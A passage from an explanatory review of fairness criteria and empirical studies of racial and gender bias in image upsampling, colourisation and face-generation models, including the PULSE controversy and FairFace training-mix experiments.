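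A system can also satisfy parity while being strongly biased towards one group. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gets half of each group right and shows everyone it gets wrong in the other groups as a member of the first. Parity holds because every group has the same success rate, but with seven groups of 100 people, 350 of the 700 outputs show the first group. Laszkiewicz and colleagues therefore measure both parity and each group's share of the outputs.

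### Fairness for every grouping at once

Developers can only reweight a training set for parity if they know which group each picture belongs to. Posterior sampling needs no such labels, and it meets the conditional criterion for every way of dividing people into groups. Jalal and colleagues describe this as meeting the criterion "obliviously", and they proved that only posterior sampling can do so for the conditional criterion. Groups can be arbitrarily narrow, such as women with glasses or people with one exact shade of skin, so if the outputs for each input contain the right share of every possible group, they must follow the posterior. A system that always returns the same picture for the same input therefore can't meet the criterion.

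The theorem assumes that the posterior is correct for the people who use the system, so its guarantee doesn't apply when the training data has a different mix of people. The conditional criterion is also hard to check in practice because, as Jalal and colleagues acknowledge, testing it requires full knowledge of how common each image is and how the inputs arise from the images.

Parity cannot hold for every grouping unless the reconstruction is perfect, and it can fail with just two ordinary groupings. For example, a system might reconstruct 80 per cent of people correctly in each of three groups, White, South Asian and East Asian, with half of its errors on each Asian group turning people into the other. Parity holds for these three groups. If the two Asian groups are merged, a South Asian person reconstructed as East Asian counts as correct, so the success rate is 90 per cent for Asian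 people but still 80 per cent for White people. Parity can hold for both groupings only if the system never confuses South Asian with East Asian people. A critic can therefore find an unfair grouping for almost any system, and a developer who promises parity has to say which grouping the promise covers.

Jalal and colleagues also give a score that, unlike accuracy or squared error, rewards posterior sampling. The penalty for each person is minus the logarithm of the probability that the output falls in that person's group. With natural logarithms, the average penalty in the 90/10 example is about 0.28 for sampling with the 90/10 mix and 0.56 for sampling with balanced training. Always returning lighter skin has an infinite penalty, because the probability is zero for darker-skinned people. The score requires group labels, but the method that does best on it can work without them.

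### Error rates, bad luck and bad pictures

Posterior sampling gives two groups the same number of errors, which affects a larger share of the smaller group. Eighty errors in each group affect most of the 100 darker-skinned people but fewer than a tenth of the 900 lighter-skinned people. Jalal and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach and trace it to a philosophical choice. Their conditional criterion treats individuals equally, and so represents groups in proportion to their size, whereas other people think that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. A developer who agrees with them can give a minority extra weight, but then needs labelled groups again.

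The conditional criterion also fixes only the chance of each result, so an individual can still receive a bad one. Statisticians have argued about this since the early days of sampling. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) cites Frederick Stephan's 1939 remark that balance in the long run is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". A darker-skinned woman with a bright face, who has a 3.6 per cent chance of keeping her skin colour, can reasonably object if it is changed, even if the sampling was unbiased.

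None of the four definitions accounts for picture quality, a limit that Jalal and colleagues acknowledge. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, think the problem is more fundamental than a missing quality check. They imagine a system that returns the same picture of a dog for every blurred dog, and varied, excellent pictures of cats for blurred cats. If the blur never hides the species, the system satisfies parity and both kinds of proportional representation for dogs and cats, although it is useless for dogs. Under a group test, a near miss and a blank picture also count as equally wrong.

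Their alternative, the Group Perceptual Index, is the statistical distance between a group's real pictures and the reconstructions of that group, so zero is perfect. A system has perfect "perceptual fairness" if the index is equal for all groups. One way to measure the distance is to take the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of pictures. By that measure, if only skin colour can go wrong in the 90/10 example, sampling with the 90/10 mix scores 0.80 for darker-skinned people and 0.09 for lighter-skinned people. With balanced training, both groups score 0.375.

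Changing the measure does not remove the trade-off. Ohayon and colleagues proved that the groups' indices cannot all be equal if the outputs taken together match real images exactly, one group has a majority and at least one group has an imperfect index. A good index also does not show that anybody's portrait looks like them, because a system can score perfectly for one group by ignoring the input and drawing a random member of that group. As with parity, equal indices can mean equally bad results.

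### Proportional to which population?

Proportional representation compares the outputs with the people shown in the inputs, but developers must set up their models before they know who those people will be. When the input is a text prompt, there is no person to compare the outputs with. Someone therefore has to choose a reference population, and that choice can decide whether a system meets the standard.

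Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Should Be Generated?* how much the assessment of a model's outputs depends on the shares they are compared with. They asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, thirty times each, and between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0 per cent of US chief executives and 49.8 per cent of US residents. In a larger test covering race, religion and sexual orientation, they compared the same outputs with equal shares for each category instead of the residents' shares. The typical score for one combination of place and role changed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models generated text, but the same calculation applies to images.

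The training set is the easiest reference to defend on practical grounds, because a model can follow it without anyone choosing categories or targets. But the website owners and photographers who produced its mix of images didn't mean to set a standard. The training set also serves users badly when the mix of people using the model differs from the mix in the images, as in the earlier example where half of the users had darker skin.

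For photographs of real people, the mix of skin colours among the sitters is easier to justify as the prior, because it makes the probabilities correct for the people in the pictures. Consider an archive in which 950 of 1,000 sitters had darker skin. With the 90/10 prior, only 20 per cent of those 950 would keep their skin colour. If the developer changed the prior to match the archive, 95 per cent would keep it, but only 11 per cent of the 50 lighter-skinned sitters would keep theirs. The sitters' mix is also hard to estimate for a public website that receives photographs from everywhere, and an archivist may not know it either.

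Some audits of text-to-image systems use a country's residents as the benchmark. For example, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares images with US Census shares, while acknowledging that any such comparison assumes a desired distribution. Zheng and colleagues defend this benchmark by arguing that a prompt naming a country invokes the people who live there, so never showing some of them in a role needs a justification. They add that residents can differ from citizens or from the intended audience, and that the argument applies to invented characters in the present day. A historical reconstruction may need a different population, since present-day census figures would be a poor guide to who sat for portraits in a Victorian studio.

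For prompts that name a job, Zheng and colleagues reject the current workforce as the default reference because unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination helped to produce its demographic shares. An artist illustrating a report on today's workforce would still want pictures that match it. Google similarly says in *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on its image generator, that the pictures should reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". Google also counts how many prompts produce people who all look alike in age, gender or skin tone. This is a weaker test than matching target shares, but it catches the worst cases without anyone having to choose a target.

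A product with users on every continent has no obvious country whose demographics it should match, which is a reason to use world population shares. But the world's mix would be wrong for almost any particular town, family album or archive. In the system that Nizam and Davis (2026) present in *Who Defines Fairness?*, users can choose equal shares, statistics for a region or the world, or a custom target. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions for different groups, and the system records the target so that others can check the results against it. Nizam and Davis describe every target as normative and do not claim that their method prevents biased targets.

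Accurate statistics can still be a bad target. For prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis use equal shares of six skin types rather than arrest records, because those records partly reflect how the police work.

### Equal shares as a default

Equal shares are attractive when the input contains no information about the person's group. Laszkiewicz and colleagues argue that in this case a system should not favour any race, and they built a benchmark score on that principle. Equal shares can be set without census data, and no listed group disappears from the outputs because it is small.

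Equal shares produce many errors when the inputs come from real people with an unequal mix. In the 90/10 example, an edge map without useful clues leaves the chance of darker skin at 10 per cent, so sampling changes the skin colour of 90 people in each group. With equal shares, 50 of the 100 darker-skinned people come out lighter and 450 of the 900 lighter-skinned people come out darker. Half of the darker-skinned people keep their skin colour instead of a tenth, but total errors rise from 180 to 500.

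Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. With the categories White and Asian, half of the pictures should show Asian people. If an auditor splits Asian into South Asian and East Asian, the target rises to two thirds, although the people are the same. Zheng and colleagues object more generally that treating categories equally gives members of small categories more weight than members of large ones, and that splitting a category gives its members still more weight.

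The case for equal shares is therefore stronger for an invented character in a sketch than for a sitter in an old photograph. Each of the 450 darkened faces would misrepresent a real sitter, but none would be an error for invented characters, who have no true skin colour.

### Whether to use racial categories at all

All these targets assume that people fall into groups that someone can list. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) objects that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when governments and other institutions created the categories and have kept changing them. The nineteenth-century US census included the categories "quadroon" and "octoroon". In 1960 the census began letting people state their own race instead of having interviewers decide it. Police records in the same area can even list different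 races for the same person.

Race also has several dimensions, which may not match for one person: how people identify themselves, which box they tick on a form, how strangers classify them, and what they look like. Image software has access only to appearance, so an audit of its outputs can at most measure perceived race. Hanna and colleagues also criticise parity-style measures in general for treating groups as interchangeable. An error rate of 20 per cent may not do the same harm to a group with a long history of exclusion as to a group without one.

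Despite these arguments, Hanna and colleagues favour keeping race in the analysis. Race affects how people treat one another even though societies invented it, and racial categories can help researchers find patterns of unequal treatment. They ask researchers to choose the dimension of race that fits the question, explain the choice and, where possible, use more than one measure. Their position is closer to the auditors' than their criticism first suggests. Laszkiewicz and colleagues, for instance, say their racial labels are imprecise and use them only as a proxy for finding bias.

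Jalal and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues as a reason to prefer a method that works without racial categories. Such a method answers part of the criticism, since no engineer has to decide who counts as Asian before the system runs. But testers still have to sort the outputs into groups to find out whether the system works. The method also doesn't allow special attention to groups that past discrimination has harmed.

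Measuring skin colour instead of race avoids some of the problem. Nizam and Davis choose it because a generated picture shows skin tone but doesn't reliably show race. Hanna and colleagues see merit in categories based on appearance, but warn against equating appearance with race, and against sorting people by facial measurements, given the history of scientific racism. Skin tone can also be hard to measure. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried automatic skin-tone estimates on FairFace and found them too inconsistent to use. Skin colour still looks like the better measure for colourisation, because a tester can compare each output directly with a colour original, and can check for uneven errors by grouping people by their skin colour in the originals. For upsampled faces or edge maps, a change in facial features may matter as much as a change in colour, so it is harder to avoid using perceived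 race.

### Showing several answers or asking

A system can avoid some of these choices by not committing to a single picture. People disagree about "representative" outputs partly because the word can mean typical, proportionate to a population, or inclusive of its variety, as Chasalow and Levy explain. The most probable output is roughly typical, posterior sampling is roughly proportionate, and a small set of clearly different pictures is meant to be inclusive.

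Taking a handful of random samples is a poor way to make such a set because it usually misses the rarer possibilities. In an example from *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, none of ten completions of a hidden eye region included glasses, though two of a hundred did. To address this, the researchers generate 100 pictures, take one at random, and keep adding the picture that differs most from those already chosen until they have five. In their user study, people found these sets more diverse than five random samples.

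For a bright face from the 90/10 example, a batch of 100 has a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one picture with darker skin. Whether that picture is among the final five depends on how the software measures difference. The researchers compared faces using features from a network trained to recognise attributes such as smiles, hair colour and glasses. If those features contain little information about skin colour, the user could still get five light-skinned faces with different expressions. The selection also favours rare pictures, so unless the software displays the probabilities, a picture with a 2 per cent chance could look as likely as the other four.

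Asking the user is better when the user knows the answer. A granddaughter can describe what her grandmother looked like, which gives the model evidence to use in place of its prior. Asking doesn't work for an archive with thousands of unnamed sitters, and a careless or prejudiced user can supply a false answer. Even a well-informed archivist given five good options usually has to publish one, unless the archive shows the alternatives beside it or leaves the photograph grey.

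## Experiments on face generators trained on a known mix

A generator that starts from random numbers has no input to condition on, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If 80 per cent of 1,000 generated faces look white, that share estimates the model's learned prior, subject to sampling error and labelling mistakes. Comparing the share with the training mix shows whether the model has reproduced the mix or distorted it. This requires a known mix, so the most informative experiments are those in which the researchers assembled the training set themselves.

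### One design, three mixes

Maluleke and colleagues drew three overlapping sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, with Black and white people in ratios of 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. They trained a separate generator on each set, using StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN adapted to small datasets. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled 1,000 faces from each generator as Black, white, neither or impossible to tell, with three workers per face. The table gives the Black share of the faces labelled as Black or white.

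| Black share of training set | Black share of outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.7% | 17.6–23.8% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 47.6–55.0% |
| 80% | 78.4% | 75.3–81.5% |

Every training share falls inside its interval. The three generators had the same design, settings, source of photographs and number of images, so the mix is by far the best explanation for the differences between them. The results also fit sampling from the prior, since a system that always returned the most common kind of face would have produced no Black faces from the 20/80 set.

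The experiment can rule out a collapse of the minority's share, but not a shift of two or three percentage points, because the shares are measured imprecisely. The width of the intervals implies that only about 650 to 700 faces per generator counted towards the shares, so the workers must have put roughly a third of all faces in the other two categories, although every training photograph was labelled Black or white. If those faces came mostly from one group, the true shares would differ from the measured ones. On 1,000 real FairFace photographs, the workers' labels matched the official ones 76 per cent of the time, though they seldom confused Black with white.

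Workers also labelled 1,000 photographs from FFHQ. They judged 69 per cent of the people to be white, 4 per cent Black and 27 per cent neither. Black people therefore made up about 5.5 per cent of those judged Black or white. A StyleGAN trained on FFHQ produced 5.7 per cent Black faces, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points.

### What truncation did to the minority

Those results are for generators without truncation, a setting that pulls each face towards the average. When Maluleke and colleagues set truncation to 0.5 on the FFHQ generator, the share of Black faces fell from 4 per cent to 0 per cent and the white share rose. The generator may still have been able to make Black faces, but they had become so rare that none appeared in a sample of this size.

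To test more settings, the researchers trained a classifier of perceived race, which agreed with the FairFace labels on 84 per cent of a test sample. They ran it on 10,000 faces at each of eleven truncation levels. Truncating the generator trained on the 80 per cent Black set increased the share of Black faces in its output. Truncation therefore favours the majority group, and disadvantages Black people in FFHQ because they are rare there.

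Workers who compared pairs of faces judged those made with truncation at 0.5 more realistic than untruncated ones 58.7 per cent of the time. Developers who tune a demo by eye will therefore tend to choose a setting that removes most of the minority faces.

### Which faces looked real

Maluleke and colleagues also asked whether a group's share of the training set affects the quality of the generated pictures of that group. Workers saw two generated faces and chose the one that looked more likely to be fake. The researchers used 54,000 such comparisons to rank 3,000 faces from the three FairFace generators.

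The best faces of each group came disproportionately from generators trained on many faces of that group. Of the 25 top-ranked white faces, 18 came from the generator trained mostly on white faces and none from the one trained mostly on Black faces. Of the 25 top-ranked Black faces, 19 came from the generator trained mostly on Black faces. This is partly because a generator trained mostly on one group produces more faces of that group to choose from. After the researchers corrected for this, the better-represented generator still produced 62 per cent of the top white faces and 57 per cent of the top Black ones, compared with the 33 per cent expected if quality were equal. The advantage almost disappears among the top 500, so it comes from a small number of very good pictures.

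White faces also ranked above Black ones, making up 48 per cent of the top quarter of the ranking, against 26 per cent for Black faces. This gap may not come from the generators. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,700 pairs of real photographs, workers preferred the white person's photograph 55.2 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Either FairFace has better photographs of white people or the workers were biased, and nobody recorded the workers' own demographics. A general preference for white faces could affect comparisons between groups but not within them, so the comparisons within each group are more trustworthy. The three generators had nearly identical scores, from 5.60 to 5.68, on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), an automatic measure of quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

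### The engineering professors

In *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), Jain, Olmo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors from highly ranked US universities, shrank them to 64 pixels square, and trained two older designs on them: DCGAN, an early and simple GAN, and ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN. Workers labelled the skin in each picture as white, non-white or impossible to tell. The non-white share was 24 per cent for the real photographs, 11.3 per cent for ProGAN's faces and 1.3 per cent for DCGAN's.

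Jain and colleagues attribute the loss to mode collapse. Few of the real photographs given to the discriminator show minority faces, so the generator gets little feedback that would train it to produce them.

The samples were small. Each generator's figure comes from 150 faces, 50 from each of three training runs. Of these, two of DCGAN's and 17 of ProGAN's were non-white. The 24 per cent baseline appears to come from 50 photographs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. DCGAN's drop is too large for chance to explain. ProGAN's is less certain. With those sample sizes, a drop that large would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time, whereas Jain and colleagues report about 0.1 per cent.

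In a larger test of gender, Microsoft's face classifier labelled 16.5 per cent of 5,000 original photographs as female, compared with 14.8 per cent of ProGAN's faces and 11.8 per cent of DCGAN's. The figure was 3.9 per cent for AdaGAN, which was designed to prevent mode collapse, but its pictures were so poor that the classifier could not assign a gender to 11.8 per cent of them.

Jain and colleagues also tested CycleGAN, which takes a photograph as input and learns to convert pictures from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. They trained it to make celebrities from CelebA look like engineering professors. The model added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They give examples of these changes but don't report how often they occurred. The task rewards the network for making faces resemble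 the professors, who were mostly white men, so the result is weaker evidence about colourisers, which are meant to reproduce the person in the photograph.

The last test used Snapchat's "My Twin" lens, a face filter that the researchers believed to be based on a similar GAN. They applied the female version to six women of colour and six white women, averaged the colour of each woman's cheeks before and after, and matched each average to the nearest shade on a L'Oréal skin chart. Five of the six women of colour came out one shade lighter and the sixth did not change. Among the white women, two came out lighter, two darker and two the same. Jain and colleagues describe this as a case study that calls for more rigorous work. Since they didn't know how Snapchat had built or trained the lens, a deliberate beauty effect is as good an explanation as a skewed dataset.

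### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the generator. DCGAN lost nearly all the non-white faces, ProGAN perhaps half, and StyleGAN2-ADA none that Maluleke and colleagues could detect. The designs appeared in that order. The amount of training also differed. Jain and colleagues made 50 passes through their photographs, showing the network about 860,000 images in total, while Maluleke and colleagues showed theirs 25 million.

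Another difference is that Jain and colleagues kept unclear faces in the total, while Maluleke and colleagues left them out. In Jain and colleagues' count, a darker-skinned face too blurred to classify therefore lowered the non-white share. This probably matters, because the non-white share of DCGAN's output dropped further when they required more workers to agree on a label. Some of the minority faces they counted as missing may have been generated, but too poorly to classify.

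A later experiment supports the first explanation, because it changed the generator but kept the same photographs and classifier. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models of several sizes and BigGAN, a GAN, on CelebA, then compared how often forty labelled traits appeared in the real and generated faces. BigGAN changed the frequencies more than the large diffusion model did, although its pictures scored about as well for quality. A small diffusion model with slightly worse pictures changed them much more. A generator can therefore make good pictures without keeping the proportions of its training set. Training DCGAN on the three FairFace sets would show how much of the clash comes from the generator's design alone.

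### Counting skin colours

Thong and colleagues examined the same datasets in a different way, by measuring skin colour from pixels. The table gives their full counts for FFHQ, for CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images derived from CelebA), and for two generators trained on FFHQ, StyleGAN3 and a diffusion model called P2.

| Faces | Light, red hue | Light, yellow hue | Dark, red hue | Dark, yellow hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
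| CelebAMask-HQ | 47.0% | 27.5% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| FFHQ | 52.8% | 13.4% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| StyleGAN3 outputs | 53.1% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 4.8% |
| P2 outputs | 53.3% | 12.0% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

StyleGAN3 reproduced all four shares to within half a percentage point. Thong and colleagues say that P2 slightly amplified the skew. This is true of hue, since the share of yellowish skin fell from 18.1 to 16.6 per cent. But the share of dark skin rose from 33.7 to 34.7 per cent, so P2 did not lighten its faces overall.

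By this measure, a third of the faces in FFHQ have dark skin, while Maluleke and colleagues' workers judged only 4 per cent to be Black. Both figures can be right, because the pixel threshold also counts tanned people, people in shadow and darker-skinned people whom viewers would not call Black. A generator could match the training data's share of dark-skinned faces while producing many fewer Black faces, so a match on skin tone is weak evidence of a match on race.

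Classifier thresholds can also exaggerate small changes in appearance. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiment, traits that are clearly present or absent changed in frequency by 0.71 percentage points on average, while traits that lie on a spectrum changed by 3.25. For traits on a spectrum, many faces are close to the threshold, so a slight change in appearance moves many of them across it. Skin tone is also on a spectrum, so if a generator makes every face slightly paler, the count of dark-skinned people may fall sharply even though no group has disappeared.

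CelebA has no race labels, so evidence about its racial mix is indirect. Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, ran an automatic classifier on the output of three generators trained on CelebA, and it labelled 75 to 85 per cent of the faces as white. They didn't run the classifier on CelebA, so these figures cannot show whether the generators amplified any imbalance in the training data. The imbalance in the output was worse for combinations of traits. In the sample from one of the diffusion models, the classifier labelled every face in the 10 to 19 age range as female.

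### A discriminator that prefers lighter faces

A GAN can get the proportions right and still have parts that treat faces differently. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested the discriminator, the network that scores how real a picture looks, from NVIDIA's published StyleGAN3. They ran it on the FFHQ photographs it had been trained on. Human raters judged 74 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring faces to be white and none to be Black. Black people were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring faces.

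The network gave higher scores to brighter pictures, although most FFHQ photographs are not especially bright, and high scores to pink hair, which is rare in the data. Its scores therefore did not simply reflect how common a feature was in the training data. In a second test with 1,043 labelled faces from Google Images, short-haired white men scored highest and long-haired Black men lowest. Regressions on the raters' descriptions suggested that brightness and colour explained only part of the racial gap.

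Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, since the generator learns from its scores. But StyleGAN3's output had almost exactly as much dark skin as FFHQ, which is evidence against this. One possible explanation is that darker faces get low scores because the generator already makes plenty of them. In GAN theory, an ideal discriminator's score reflects how common a kind of face is among real photographs relative to generated ones. This discriminator is clearly not ideal, since it favours pink hair, and its bias might still affect the quality of darker faces or influence the generator earlier in training. The bias would do direct harm if someone used the scores to filter generated pictures.

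### Diffusion models and poor fit

Perera and Patel (2023) reported in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* that diffusion models amplify racial skew. They trained one on 28,760 FairFace photographs, of which 57.5 per cent showed white people and 42.5 per cent Black people. The generated faces were 66 per cent white and 34 per cent Black. Their race classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on real photographs, so its error rate is much too small to explain a shift of that size. The majority gender's share also rose between the training data and the generated faces, from 55.3 to 58 per cent female with FFHQ and from 51.4 to 54 per cent male with FairFace. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) likewise reports that diffusion models accentuate imbalances in race, gender and age.

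Perera and Patel then trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2-ADA on subsets of 300 to 10,000 photographs, perfectly balanced by race. The GANs kept this balance at every size, which agrees with Maluleke and colleagues' findings. The diffusion models produced mostly white faces, and the skew was greatest with 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. The training photographs had no imbalance to amplify, so something else must have caused the skew.

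The diffusion models evidently did not learn the larger training sets well, which may explain the result. With 10,000 photographs, the GAN's FID was 18 for white faces and 17 for Black ones, while the diffusion model's was 97 and 89. The diffusion model's scores are very poor, and worse than those of the diffusion models trained on only 300 photographs. A badly fitted network may get overall brightness wrong as well as proportions, and a classifier could then count washed-out faces as white people. With very few photographs, the diffusion models had a different fault. They copied training pictures, some more often than others.

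Better-fitted diffusion models do not show a skew this large. P2 matched the mix of skin tones in FFHQ to within a percentage point, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the shifts in their models small. Perera and Patel's result is best read as a warning about badly fitted diffusion models, which smaller developers may well use, rather than about diffusion in general.

### Adding or inventing faces

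If the training mix causes the skew, changing the mix should reduce it. In *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models*, Yu, Betke and Bargal (2025) tested this by adding KenyanFaceHQ, a curated set of high-quality photographs of Black people, to the training data of diffusion models. They report significantly less racial and skin-tone bias in the generated faces, and image quality remained high. In practice, a developer would also add photographs, since few would discard most of their white faces to balance the data. This is a weaker test of cause than the FairFace experiment, because adding a new collection also enlarges the dataset and introduces different cameras, lighting and backgrounds.

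Collecting photographs is slow and raises problems of consent, so other researchers fill gaps in the data with generated people. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) built *SynthFaces*, a dataset of 150,000 captioned pictures of about 15,000 invented people. One network produces a numerical description of a face for a requested age, race and gender, a second turns it into a portrait, and further models place the person in a scene. On a measure where zero means equal shares in every category, SynthFaces scores 0.048 and FFHQ 0.449.

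Before filtering, the shares were almost equal. Removing flawed pictures and near-duplicates improved image quality but raised the imbalance in age from about 0.0001 to 0.12, because the discarded pictures were spread unevenly across age groups. The imbalance in race rose only to 0.007. The near-duplicates occurred mainly in combinations of traits that were rare among the roughly 50,000 real faces used to train the first network, which means that the system could generate enough faces for those groups but struggled to make them look like different people. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that what the underlying generators learned from their own skewed data limits the variety within each group.

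They then used SynthFaces to retrain part of a system that makes new pictures of a given person. On a test with balanced demographics, the similarity between the original and generated faces rose from 68.6 to 71.3, with gains across racial and age groups. On prompts that placed people in richer scenes, the scores for similarity and matching the prompt fell by 0.3 to 2 points. A face-recognition network trained on similar synthetic faces had more even error rates than two rivals but lower overall accuracy.

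Developers can also adjust the output without changing the training data. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) generate a batch of images with an existing diffusion model, use a classifier to compare the batch with a target mix, and make small changes to the noise-removal steps to bring it closer to the target. A penalty on large changes keeps the pictures realistic. They report a closer match to the targets than earlier methods achieved, without retraining the model. A skewed training set therefore need not produce skewed output, provided that somebody chooses a target and trusts the classifier. The method suits a batch of invented faces better than a single portrait, because a target mix for a batch can't be used to determine the correct output for one person.

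### From random faces to ambiguous photographs

The three FairFace generators are strong evidence that the training mix causes the output mix, because little else differed between them. They are not enough to predict what a model with the same prior would produce from a particular grey photo or outline, because that also depends on the clues in the input and on the rule for choosing one picture from the possible ones.

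In the earlier invented example, a model with a 20/80 mix gave darker skin to 20 per cent of its outputs when it sampled and to none when it returned the most probable picture. A count of its randomly generated faces would be the same in both cases.

Networks such as pix2pix do not learn to generate random faces. A colouriser of this kind may also learn a shortcut that would not help a generator without inputs, such as giving all skin the same beige, which avoids large errors.

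Randomly generated faces also have no originals to compare them with, so they can't be used to detect errors about individuals. Detecting those errors requires degrading photographs of known people, reconstructing them, and comparing the results with the originals. Researchers have used this method to test upsamplers trained on UnfairFace, a deliberately skewed subset of FairFace.

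## Experiments on blurred and partial photographs

In June 2020 a programmer put an easy-to-run version of PULSE, an upsampling program, online. The next day a Twitter user fed it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back the face of a white man. Other people soon had similar results. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the program also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look distinctly white. VentureBeat reported that it gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. The pictures started a public argument about whether the training data or the algorithm was to blame, a question that later experiments have partly answered.

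### How PULSE searches for a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for turning tiny portraits into sharp ones. Its largest enlargement is from 256 pixels to more than a million. Most upsamplers are trained on pairs of small and large pictures, but PULSE needs no training of its own. It uses a StyleGAN that NVIDIA had already trained on FFHQ and searches for a generated face that matches the input when shrunk to the same size.

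PULSE starts from a random list of numbers, which StyleGAN turns into a face. PULSE shrinks that face, compares it with the input, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. Two restrictions keep the faces realistic. The first keeps the search on the surface of a sphere, because nearly all the random lists used to train StyleGAN lie at about the same distance from the centre. The second concerns StyleGAN's 18 layers, which normally all receive the same list. PULSE lets the 18 lists differ, because otherwise it rarely finds a match, but adds a penalty that keeps them similar.

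The input to PULSE has colour, unlike a grey photo. Each pixel holds the average colour of a 64 × 64 block of pixels in the large picture, and the output has to reproduce those averages. Lighting can make up for a difference in skin colour, so many faces fit the same input, and PULSE returns whichever one its search reaches. It doesn't weigh the candidates by their probability, so it isn't posterior sampling, nor is it strictly a search for the most probable output.

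The first public version of the program also failed to report when its search found no matching image, so some of the faces that circulated may not have matched their inputs.

Menon and colleagues missed the problem because they tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of CelebA in which almost 90 per cent of the faces are white. On those photographs the search never failed, and human raters rated the results' quality 3.60 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. Menon, who is Indian, later tried the program on himself. He told The Register that it sometimes worked but often made him look white (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020).

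### The argument over data and algorithms

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama picture by tweeting that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contains mainly photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied, "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

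The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange that followed. LeCun said he had been talking about this particular case, and listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. He still thought data was the main source in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features from raw pixels. He preferred to address this by showing the network an equal number of examples from each category during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice.

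El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the loss function would matter even if the training set were the whole American population. He wrote that squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. The general point is sound, but the example seems to be reversed. Squared error favours the mean and absolute error favours the median, and in a mostly white population the median is lighter than the mean.

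Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the failure to test the program on people of colour was "astounding" negligence. Her complaint was about who gets to build such systems and what they think to check, not about loss functions. A better training set might have prevented the Obama picture, but it would not have addressed that complaint.

Menon and colleagues first wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", while allowing for other factors. They then added a section to their paper that considered four explanations:

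- The sphere might have excluded people of colour. Changing its radius seemed to make no difference.
- Matching faces might be harder to find for some groups. On FairFace photographs, the search succeeded for 79 per cent of Black people, 83 per cent of white people and 87 to 90 per cent of the other groups.
- The search might have overlooked suitable faces that StyleGAN could make. Many random starting points seemed to make no difference.
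- StyleGAN itself might favour white faces. They cited an earlier study in which 72.6 per cent of its faces were white, 10.1 per cent Black and 3.4 per cent Indian.

They settled on the last explanation. The success rates are evidence against the second one, since white people had the second-lowest rate. However, a search counts as successful if it finds any matching face, even one of the wrong race, so these figures don't measure the bias people had complained about. The artist Mario Klingemann also contradicted the third finding. He used the same StyleGAN with his own search method and different random starting points, and got more non-white faces from the Obama photograph. Neither side published counts, so what they released could not settle the disagreement.

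### Cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues then ran a controlled test with animals, whose species a classifier can identify more reliably than a person's race. They trained StyleGAN2 generators on different mixes of cats and dogs, shrank new photographs to between 1 × 1 and 8 × 8 pixels, and enlarged them with either PULSE or posterior sampling. Both methods used the same generator, so any difference in their results comes from the algorithm. The test photographs had the same mix as the training set.

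The table gives the number of animals that came out as the wrong species from 8 × 8 inputs.

| Training mix | Test photographs | PULSE, cats wrong | PULSE, dogs wrong | Sampling, cats wrong | Sampling, dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 50% cats | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 160 | 179 | 119 | 146 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |

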